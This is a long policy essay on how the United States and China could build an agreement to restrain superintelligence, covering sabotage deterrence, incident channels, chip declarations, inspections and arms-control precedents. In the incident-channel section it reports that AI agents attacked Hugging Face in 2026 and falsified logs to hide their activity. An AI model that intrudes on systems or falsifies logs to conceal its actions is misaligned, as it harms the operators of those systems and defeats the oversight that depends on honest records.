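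Most arms control agreements leave such threats unspoken. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Clear conditions could also prevent a government from using AI as a pretext for some other war. But Scher and colleagues base the right to act early on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not one, and lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before an attack happens. Parties could consent to a wider right among themselves, but states outside the agreement would not have consented to it.

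Their precedents include the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iraq and Iran, China and the United States could do comparable damage in return, and both have nuclear weapons.

The draft's formal procedure can't punish either power. Each has a veto on the Executive Council, so it could block a finding against itself, as well as any sanctions or challenge inspection. An appeal to the UN Security Council would fail because both have a veto there too. Majority voting would formally remove this obstacle, but neither power is likely to join a body in which smaller states could authorise an attack on it.

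That leaves each power to punish the other by itself, which Article XII permits without the Council's approval. But it is hard to believe that China would honour its promise not to retaliate if the United States struck a Chinese data centre, or that the United States would honour its own if China struck an American one. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

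Other countries could add some pressure. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could stop supplying China, but they depend too much on the United States to cut off US supplies too. So the most credible penalty for a great power is that its rival will also stop complying. The INF Treaty relied on little else, and it kept a class of missiles out of both arsenals for many years. But neither side could have won a war with one secret missile type, so both had time to notice a violation and respond. An AI agreement can rely on the same penalty only if its limits keep breakout times long.

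### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that deterrence can come before any treaty. A state that built superintelligence could dominate all others if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. In the paper's account, rival great powers would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, by covert sabotage if possible and by open attack if necessary. Expecting this, no state would try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

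Sabotage avoids one problem with penalties, which have to outweigh the prize to work. That is nearly impossible if the prize is world domination, but successful sabotage takes the prize away. Hendrycks and his co-authors also claim that this standoff is the default, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt but very expensive to protect. If they are right, governments would only have to recognise the standoff, not spend years negotiating it.

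Keeping the standoff stable would still take some cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want governments to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services, and large data centres to be built far from cities. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear attack. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that could show its project was harmless would be less likely to have it sabotaged.

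Hendrycks and colleagues see inspections as useful but have little faith in a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. The history of arms control only partly supports the claim about treaties. Washington and Moscow kept several agreements for long periods without threatening to bomb each other over violations, although both had powerful armed forces.

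A threat of sabotage deters only if the target knows what would trigger it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists the requirements: there must be clear limits that other states can monitor, and the state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. Security at AI projects must also be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Developers have strong reasons to improve their security, so it may not stay within that range.

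Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only a military attack would remain, and the standoff would become much more dangerous. A government might wrongly believe that its rival was training a forbidden model at a particular site and attack it, risking nuclear war. The standoff also depends on shared beliefs. If one leader thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that the other side is bluffing, they may continue a project that the other side feels compelled to stop. This seems a serious problem because Trump and Xi have described the danger of AI so differently.

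Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage could only delay AI. Chips and algorithms would continue to improve, and eventually a dangerous system would no longer need a large, visible data centre. A long standoff might also lead states to train AI systems to fight and outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, which could make those systems harder to control. However, they do not reject deterrence, because an unrestricted race also carries a risk of nuclear war and they can't say which risk is greater. They think deterrence would deserve particular attention if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage appeared imminent.

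Another drawback of using sabotage to enforce an agreement is that the saboteur has to choose between avoiding retaliation and sending a clear message. If it stays hidden, the target may put the failure down to an accident and try again, but claiming responsibility invites a response. An agreement could help by defining which projects are unacceptable and giving the accused state a chance to stop before anyone acts.

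### Can a leading state reassure its rivals?

Threats work better when the target believes that compliance will keep it safe. A state that obeys every limit may still fear that its rival will cheat, win and then destroy it. That fear gives it a reason to cheat first or to attack while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reduce this fear by convincing other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made that easy. Patell and Guest want to prevent a war rather than enforce a treaty, but the same reassurance would weaken one of the main motives for breaking an agreement.

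Patell and Guest consider two kinds of measure. Costly signals are actions that a government with aggressive plans would lose too much by imitating, or that make it damaging for a government to break a promise later. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose credibility by going back on it. Foreclosure guarantees go further and make the feared action very difficult or impossible. The options they examine include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, changing who can authorise military uses of AI, and using hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. They treat some of the stronger guarantees as speculative because those guarantees depend on technology that does not exist.

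Costly signals face two problems that a decisive advantage makes worse. The prize may be so large that an aggressive government would willingly behave well for years and then break its word. A cost that looks heavy today could also seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The type shift problem is that intentions can change. Even if Beijing trusted the current US president, it could not know who would be in office when the system was ready, or whether the same person would behave differently with so much power. American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

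Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But they think real governments are less certain. A promise can therefore be useful without being completely believable. To use invented numbers, suppose a Chinese official sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first in that case, and a 50% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 12.5%. If American measures reduced the last figure to 20%, the combined chance would fall to 5%. That might be enough to persuade the official that neither an attack nor a secret programme is worth the risk. The measures might also need to last only until China caught up.

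Putting stability before advantage has some precedent. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to give itself the best chance of winning one. They present restraint as in America's own interest, since even a successful war against a major power would do the country terrible harm.

RAND researchers have looked for alternatives to preventive attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the sabotage proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr's later paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), proposes making the systems that support AI more resilient to deter conflict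 without disrupting American progress.

Making AI projects resilient to sabotage weakens deterrence, because the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues requires projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to race. But resilience also gives rivals less reason to strike first. It is safer if the main danger is a mistaken or panicked attack, but worse if the main danger is a state that is about to build something it can't control, because other states would find it harder to stop. An agreement could ease this trade-off by protecting declared and inspected data centres from attack, but not hidden ones. A state would then have a further reason to declare its chips, provided it trusted the others not to use the declarations as a list of targets.

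## In what order could the steps be taken?

A government might begin by promising to report accidents, then decide on further steps once it has seen how its rival behaves. Reporting accidents reveals much less than disclosing the locations of data centres, which a government that fears an attack on them won't do first. The table sets out one possible sequence.

| Step | What it requires | What it reveals | What depends on it |
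|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Reporting duties for companies, a shared threshold, staff on both sides | Embarrassing failures and some technical detail | Working contacts for questions about data |
| Exchange of data on chips and data centres | Legal power to collect figures from owners and manufacturers | The size and rough location of computing power | Inspections, which need a declaration to check |
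| Trial inspections | Access to a few sites and tools that both sides trust | Site layouts and some working practices | Limits, which need checks that work |
| Conditional limits | A threshold, regular inspections and agreed responses | How close each developer is to the limit | Terms that other states can judge before joining |
| Wider membership | Benefits for members and rules on trade with outsiders | Computing power in host states | Stricter limits, which outsiders could otherwise undercut |

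Governments could exchange figures on chips without ever having reported an accident to each other. Inspections and limits depend much more on the steps before them, because inspectors need declarations to check, and a government that accepts a limit before it can detect a breach is relying on its rival's word.

### How an incident channel could work

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, but neither government published any rules for it. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that Bessent included the channel in his November plans for the dialogue without saying whether it was operating.

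The rules could be short. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Governments concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The convention covers releases of radiation that cross a border and could affect safety in another country, so states need not report every fault at a power station.

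**Domestic reporting** has to come first, because a government can't pass on a warning it never receives. In the United States, Trump's executive order on evaluating frontier models is voluntary for companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline is far too long for a channel meant to prevent a crisis.

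When the deadline starts also matters. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A duty to report within a day of confirming the cause would have produced a warning about a week after the attack ended. A duty to report on reasonable suspicion would produce earlier warnings but more false alarms. The victim's government may also notice an attack first, so officials should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings.

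**The threshold** for a warning could be unauthorised access or harm. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings, but many would concern trivial events. The governments could use both thresholds: technical staff would report any unauthorised entry, and ministers would hear only about serious harm or the threat of it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

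**Staff** need to be available and allowed to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had a direct line. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They could exchange their own and their deputies' names, agree on terms in both languages and make regular test calls. Operators of the Washington-Moscow line tested it every hour.

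Having to share **sensitive information** could make companies and governments reluctant to use the channel. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect it. A useful warning would list the network addresses involved and the systems affected, and say whether the agents were still running and how to block them. It would not need to include the model's parameters. The method of entry is harder to handle, because the victim needs it to fix the flaw but could also use it to break into other systems with the same flaw. The sender could tell the software's maker first and withhold the full method from the other government until a patch was ready.

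Suppose that AI agents from an American company's safety exercise enter the computers of a Chinese electricity company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

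A prompt warning would help because attackers seldom announce themselves. As an invented example, suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They think Washington would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. If the warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to about 5%. If it does not, the chance rises to about 66%. Opening the channel would therefore make silence more alarming, which is a strong reason to get domestic reporting working first.

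A government could also send a false warning to disguise an attack, so companies would need to keep records that the other side's technicians could examine. VOA reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, so companies would have to store copies of the records where agents could not change them.

### From declared data to trial inspections

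In the second step, each government would declare how many advanced chips its country had, who owned them and how much power its large data centres could use. China might reveal more new information than the United States, especially about Huawei's production and smuggled chips, even though the United States would declare more computing power.

Governments could reduce the risk of creating a target list by exchanging totals first. Each would also hand over its full list of locations, with every entry encrypted with a separate key. Inspectors could later choose an entry at random and request only its key. The owner could not change the list after handing it over, and the rival would not learn every location at once.

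States would do best to exchange the data before a limit looks likely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips to keep some outside the monitoring system. An early declaration would give inspectors a record from before governments had much reason to hide anything.

The parties could then inspect one or two data centres in each country, with no penalty attached to the results. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Their governments had already signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American doubts about measuring Soviet explosions helped delay ratification. The two governments agreed on new verification procedures in 1990, and the treaty formally took effect that December.

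A trial requires equipment that neither side suspects of spying. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, the observed country could examine the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. A data centre's owner could likewise examine a network-monitoring device or supply its own. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and deploy prototypes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that such early work can reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

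### Which research can rivals share?

Building inspection tools together could itself help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest assessing joint safety research for four dangers:

- It may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than the country sharing the work.
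- It may expose sensitive information.
- It may give a participant an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

Some safety research fails the first test. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, made models more useful as well as safer. Research on testing models for biological or nuclear dangers may reveal national security information. Bucknall and colleagues find verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation. A better way to count chips, for instance, does not make a model more capable. However, a jointly developed device could still contain a backdoor unless both sides could inspect it and build it themselves.

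By these criteria, the incident channel is a good place to start, since it mainly needs common procedures. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models before release needs more care. Officials could compare how they document tests and how they decide whether a model passes, while keeping the most dangerous test questions secret.

Selective sharing has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

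### Conditional limits and more members

A conditional limit on the size of training runs applies to each party only while the other complies and inspections continue. The first limit could be slightly above the largest run planned for the next few months, so that nobody would have to cancel a project. After testing their checks under that limit, the parties could lower it at each renewal.

Small steps also reduce what a party can lose by trusting the other. In the earlier game with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state that restrained itself scored 3 points if its rival did the same and −1 if the rival raced, so it risked losing 4 points. If the parties could divide the limit into ten equal steps, the state would risk 0.4 points at a time. Small steps offer this protection when cheating brings ordinary gains, but not when cheating on one step could bring a decisive advantage.

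Most states could join after the United States and China had shown that the limits worked. Chip suppliers such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to help sooner, because inspectors would need their production and sales records for the second step. These governments would have less reason to provide the records if they had to wait until the last step to discuss the terms.

### The ozone treaties

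Governments could also use a framework convention to create a permanent negotiating process before they agree on any limit. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines whether this would work for AI, and *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and Clare) proposes a convention with protocols on particular dangers.

The ozone treaties are the best-known success of this method. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on research, monitoring and sharing information. Governments had discussed limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer but could not agree, so they adopted the convention and continued negotiating. In September 1987 they concluded the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and required industrial countries to halve it before the end of the century. Later decisions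 turned the cuts into a phase-out, with nearly every country taking part, as Gan notes.

Several of the Montreal Protocol's rules would be useful for AI. The protocol measured cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals against consumption in 1986, so companies could not gain a larger allowance by increasing production after the deal. An AI agreement could use each country's chip holdings on a date before the agreement. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, and allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten existing cuts for every party. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a vote on AI, but without one, either could block changes to an outdated threshold.

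The ozone comparison is less encouraging about time. Thirty months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and a tonne of CFCs was no more harmful at the end than at the beginning. But Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, which over thirty months would be a fall of about 16-fold to nearly 28,000-fold. A convention could still be useful for AI, but negotiators could not safely leave everything about compute to a later protocol.

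### Promise, executive agreement or treaty?

The quickest legal form is a political commitment, which creates no duty under international law. The September 2026 announcements about the channel appear to be this kind of commitment, judging by the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Leaders can make one in a day, but their successors can drop it just as quickly.

An American president can also conclude an executive agreement, either on the president's own authority or with approval from ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Such an agreement can bind the United States internationally as firmly as a treaty does. American constitutional law uses "treaty" more narrowly, for an agreement that requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there. The online essay *Treaties Don't Exist* reports that 94% of the international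 agreements the United States completed from 1946 to 1999 were not treaties in this narrower sense. It gives a tax deal with Chile as an example of a recent treaty, which took 13 years from signature to ratification.

The channel could begin as a political commitment, and an executive agreement could later set its rules. Data exchange and inspections would probably need legislation if companies refused to cooperate. Presidents have less freedom to agree to limits, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress to commit the United States to limit its armaments. It is unclear whether the law covers commercial AI chips, but a limit without support in Congress would be easy to challenge and hard to impose on companies.

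One negotiation can produce agreements in more than one form. In 1972, Richard Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate, while both houses of Congress approved an interim agreement on offensive missiles. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents its provisions on superintelligence in a single text but predicts that governments will divide them among several treaties. Dividing them would let the easier parts take effect while the Senate debated the rest. Even a formal treaty can be abandoned, as when Trump left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress.

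### Two longer plans

Scher and colleagues describe their draft agreement as an end goal that governments would reach in stages. The United States and China would lead, and the coalition would expand to as many countries as possible. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features on the chips could distinguish permitted from forbidden work, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

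The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released Plan A in July 2026. Six people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan gives the main dates as an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

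*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an initial agreement, before the 2035 pause, to temporarily stop research on AI capabilities. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the text, explains that the two countries would take joint control of new chip supplies, find existing chips, and put both in data centres that each side could audit. In the early 2030s, companies would resume training stronger models under a capability ceiling that the two countries raised together. They would stop again in 2035 and use AI systems at about the level of top human geniuses to work on alignment.

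Both plans begin with the two leading powers and rely on finding the chips. They differ mainly in what happens once monitoring works. Scher and colleagues would keep capabilities low until alignment research had succeeded, while Plan A would let them rise so that AI could help with that research. Supporters of Plan A also think a long halt would eventually collapse or give a covert project time to succeed. Letting capabilities rise makes sense if the stronger systems remain controllable, but if they don't, the plan would itself create the danger that the research is meant to address.

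The timetable also depends on locating 98.5% of existing chips. That looks very difficult in China, where Epoch AI estimates that companies had slightly more than 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, plus about 660,000 smuggled ones. If those estimates are roughly right, inspectors could miss only about 25,000 H100-equivalents. Even if they found all the chips that weren't smuggled, they would need to find about 96% of the smuggled ones. By 2029 those chips may be a small part of the total, but the count would be much easier if it started earlier. The 2035 pause would also last more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that Gan's main example supports.

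Critics find gaps in the order of Plan A's steps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that China and the United States could destroy each other's computing power before they have a procedure for settling disputes. Plan A also proposes putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they would be vulnerable by design. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could encourage a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. Both objections suggest that the parties should have a dispute procedure and a tested channel for communicating during incidents before they install any means of destruction.

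Washington could also regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. It would not have to wait for Beijing, and the rules could create the reporting duties that the first two steps need. But strict limits would reduce the American lead if China did not follow.

### Is there time for small steps?

Governments are more likely to accept small steps. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* favours separate agreements on specific problems, where governments have less to bargain over. However, the problems AI poses may change before governments have taken all the steps.

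In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the spread of untracked chips, better algorithms and growing economic dependence on AI. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. For example, states could reconsider a refusal to admit inspectors, but nobody could recall a dangerous model after its release.

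Even an unreleased model could change what an agreement had to monitor. A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model, its government could never fully prove to others that the company had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch small groups of chips as well as large training centres.

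Barnett's analysis assumes that governments might want high assurance and would rely on limits to training compute. The analysis matters less to a government that would settle for company reports or legal liability. Barnett also doubts that anyone could recognise the point of no return in advance, so the paper gives no deadline for an agreement. Its warning is still a good reason not to take the five steps strictly one at a time.

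Governments could open an incident channel, start collecting chip records and develop inspection tools at the same time, keeping the records at home until they were ready to exchange them. Waiting for the channel to build trust before collecting records would use up time without making the later steps easier, and chips would keep spreading and algorithms improving in the meantime. Limits on releasing the most dangerous models might have to come before wider membership or even a full exchange of data, because a release is one of the few actions that no later agreement could undo.

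## Must the details be settled before negotiations begin?

If governments worked on several steps at once, they would have to open talks before anyone knew the final rules for inspections or limits. Sceptics see this as a reason to wait, since nobody can yet say what a treaty on superintelligence would contain. Supporters of an agreement disagree about how to answer the sceptics, and therefore about what to prepare.

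### Start from the goal

Some supporters think the objection misunderstands how diplomacy works. Governments that open trade talks know that they want more trade and which industries they mean to protect, but they find out what the tariffs will be only by bargaining. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

- Governments share, or could come to share, the aim of preventing a superintelligence that nobody controls.
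- States with a shared aim can work out the rules while they negotiate.
- Treaties can include procedures for updating their rules, so some details can stay open even at signature.

If all three hold, not knowing the final terms is no reason to delay negotiations, and delay leaves less time to work those terms out. Supporters of this view still want experts to study thresholds and inspections, but they think negotiations can begin before the experts finish.

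### Start from a full text

Scher and colleagues at MIRI took the opposite approach and drafted every article. They think leaders may one day become alarmed and want to act quickly, and will then need measures that are ready to negotiate. A full text also lets them answer the charge that such an agreement is unthinkable, because they can cite a precedent for each article. They caution that a precedent shows that governments can put a mechanism in place, but not that it would work for AI. They also call their numbers guesses and leave many definitions to annexes that nobody has written yet.

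Drafting a treaty means making choices that a general aim leaves open. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* suggests asking whether a proposed treaty would prevent the feared outcome and whether other countries could verify compliance. Neither question can be answered until someone writes down what the treaty forbids.

An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defined a large chip cluster only by its speed. The later version also counts memory, so it covers chips that calculate slowly but can hold a very large model. Redrafting closed a gap that readers of a one-page proposal would probably never have noticed.

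The terms on who holds power changed much more. In the earlier version, a 15-member council decided most questions by majority vote. Five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. The limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP stayed the same. If a single organisation can change its mind this much about who decides, governments are unlikely to accept either version as written.

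### Wait for the crisis, with short proposals ready

Leicht doubts that any preventive design will survive negotiations, because governments' interests and opinions will change before the talks end. He expects "a posteriori" governance, meaning agreements that respond to something AI has already done. Leaders would meet at short notice, with hastily assembled advisers, and deal with one urgent problem at a time. They would have no time to set up a large institution or study a long treaty.

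Leicht therefore wants researchers to keep short, modular proposals "in the drawer". A government should be able to adopt one part and ignore the rest, and each part should still be useful if few states join or enforcement is weak. The proposals should use the language of the officials who would handle them, such as labour or security specialists. Leicht also wants countries that often host or mediate talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn about AI beforehand.

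Scher and colleagues also expect a sudden opening and want a proposal ready for it, but they disagree with this view about how much leaders will accept when it comes. Leaders are more likely to agree to a short proposal in a crisis meeting, but it may deal only with the danger that caused the crisis. After a cyberattack, for example, they might restrict models that are good at hacking and do nothing about automated AI research.

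### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Baruch Plan is a natural example to cite against settling the details first. In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study the international control of atomic energy. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had prepared its report by March. The report proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous operations, from uranium mines to plants making bomb material, because the consultants did not think inspection alone could keep national programmes peaceful.

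Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified plan in June. He added punishments for violators that no state could veto. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko offered a Soviet plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, all of which were American, and then set up controls.

In September, the commission's scientific committee reported that the available facts gave no reason to think control was technically impossible. Washington and Moscow disagreed instead about who would give something up first and whether a great power could block its own punishment. The American plan gave no details on the first question, because it set no date for destroying American bombs.

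The commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. It is therefore only partly right to say, as is common, that the plan was rejected. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* describes haggling that continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, after which the commission was of little use and was dissolved in 1952.

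Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the talks had failed by the end of 1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had. A vaguer proposal would probably have failed too, so the case is weak evidence against detailed proposals.

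This history also offers some encouragement to people who draft full texts. Within about three months, a radical plan by a group of consultants became the basis of official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, however, that such support can be "tenuous and cynical", and that this is a single case that differs greatly from AI. In the 1940s, for example, governments controlled nuclear technology, and everyone had seen its effects on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

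### The pandemic agreement

Negotiations on a pandemic agreement began with much less detail. In March 2021, leaders of more than 20 countries joined the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) in calling for a treaty, and in December the WHO's member states agreed to negotiate one. They all wanted to handle the next pandemic better than Covid-19, but disagreed on what that meant. Many rich countries emphasised early detection and rapid sharing of samples of new pathogens. Many poorer countries, which had waited longest for vaccines, wanted guaranteed supplies and the technology to make their own.

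Negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement missed their deadline of May 2024, and the United States left the talks the following January. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The agreement contains some commitments, although some critics say it has none. Under its planned exchange system, participating manufacturers would aim to offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. But governments left the rules for exchanging pathogen samples for these products to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex.

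Leaving details open helped governments adopt a text, but it did not settle the dispute that mattered most to them. This weakens the argument that rules will follow from a shared goal. Campaigners against superintelligence agree on what they want to stop, but governments will do the negotiating, and they may fear different things, as American and Chinese statements about AI risk suggest. Governments are more likely to agree on a narrow aim, such as preventing any system from escaping human control, than on "safe AI". Before discussing any threshold, negotiators could test this by asking each government which outcome it wants to prevent.

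### The seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Scientists worked on how to verify a nuclear test ban long before governments agreed to one. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and recommended a worldwide network of about 170 control posts on land, with others on ships. Negotiations on a ban began that October.

In January 1959, the Americans presented new data suggesting that the monitoring network would find it harder to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviets suspected an excuse and resisted reopening the experts' conclusions. By early 1963, the two sides were arguing over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. That summer they agreed to a ban that left out underground tests, so they did not have to settle the number of inspections.

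The Group of Scientific Experts grew out of a Swedish attempt to make partial progress while a full ban on nuclear tests was out of reach. Console's *The GSE Story* traces it to two Swedish working papers of March 1976. On 22 July, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group, made up mostly of seismologists, to study how countries could jointly detect and identify earthquakes and explosions. The seismologists did not have to decide whether to ban tests, which made it easier for rival governments to let them work together.

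The group proved durable. Its members unanimously adopted their third report to the Conference on Disarmament in 1984, a few months after the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks, and they held their 32nd session in the summer of 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). They moved from reviewing research to designing a network and running international trials, the last of which was global. Formal negotiations on a complete ban began only in 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

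Much of the delay in reaching a ban after the late 1960s was political. By then, seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the 1958 network, so the ban did not have to wait twenty years for the science. The group gave the negotiators of the 1990s a seismic system that experts from both sides had designed and tested. Some technical work could still be done during the talks, when negotiators added networks to detect radioactive material and sound waves in the ocean and atmosphere.

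Good preparation did not bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. The IAEA describes a monitoring system of 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. In EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the organisation that runs the system, says his staff operate it "as if we were into force". But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia revoked its own in 2023. This political requirement has kept the treaty from taking effect for three decades, even though the seismic network works.

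A similar group for AI could start by developing ways to count chips and testing network-monitoring devices. Washington and Beijing could set it up through their new dialogue without agreeing that any limit was desirable. It could not take two decades, because better algorithms would make some of its work obsolete by then. But chip records require much less new technology than secure hardware, so the group could produce something useful before solving the harder problems.

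### Were the successful reactive agreements short?

Leicht's main examples of reactive governance are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Both were narrow and followed years of visible danger or expense, as his account predicts, but neither was a short text improvised in a crisis.

The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing to scrap 66 American, British and Japanese warships, many of which he named. The negotiators changed parts of the list, notably to let Japan keep the battleship *Mutsu*, but they signed the treaty less than three months later. As MIRI points out, the treaty names the ships to be scrapped. Hughes could be so specific because everyone knew how to count battleships, and the detail probably made the talks faster by letting each navy see at once what it and its rivals would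 lose.

The Iran deal took about twenty months to negotiate after an interim agreement in November 2013. It runs to more than 100 pages with its annexes and sets limits as exact as a 300-kilogram cap on low-enriched uranium. No leader could have settled those details at a crisis meeting. The interim agreement is a better model for what Leicht has in mind, since it was only a few pages long and froze parts of Iran's nuclear programme while the talks continued.

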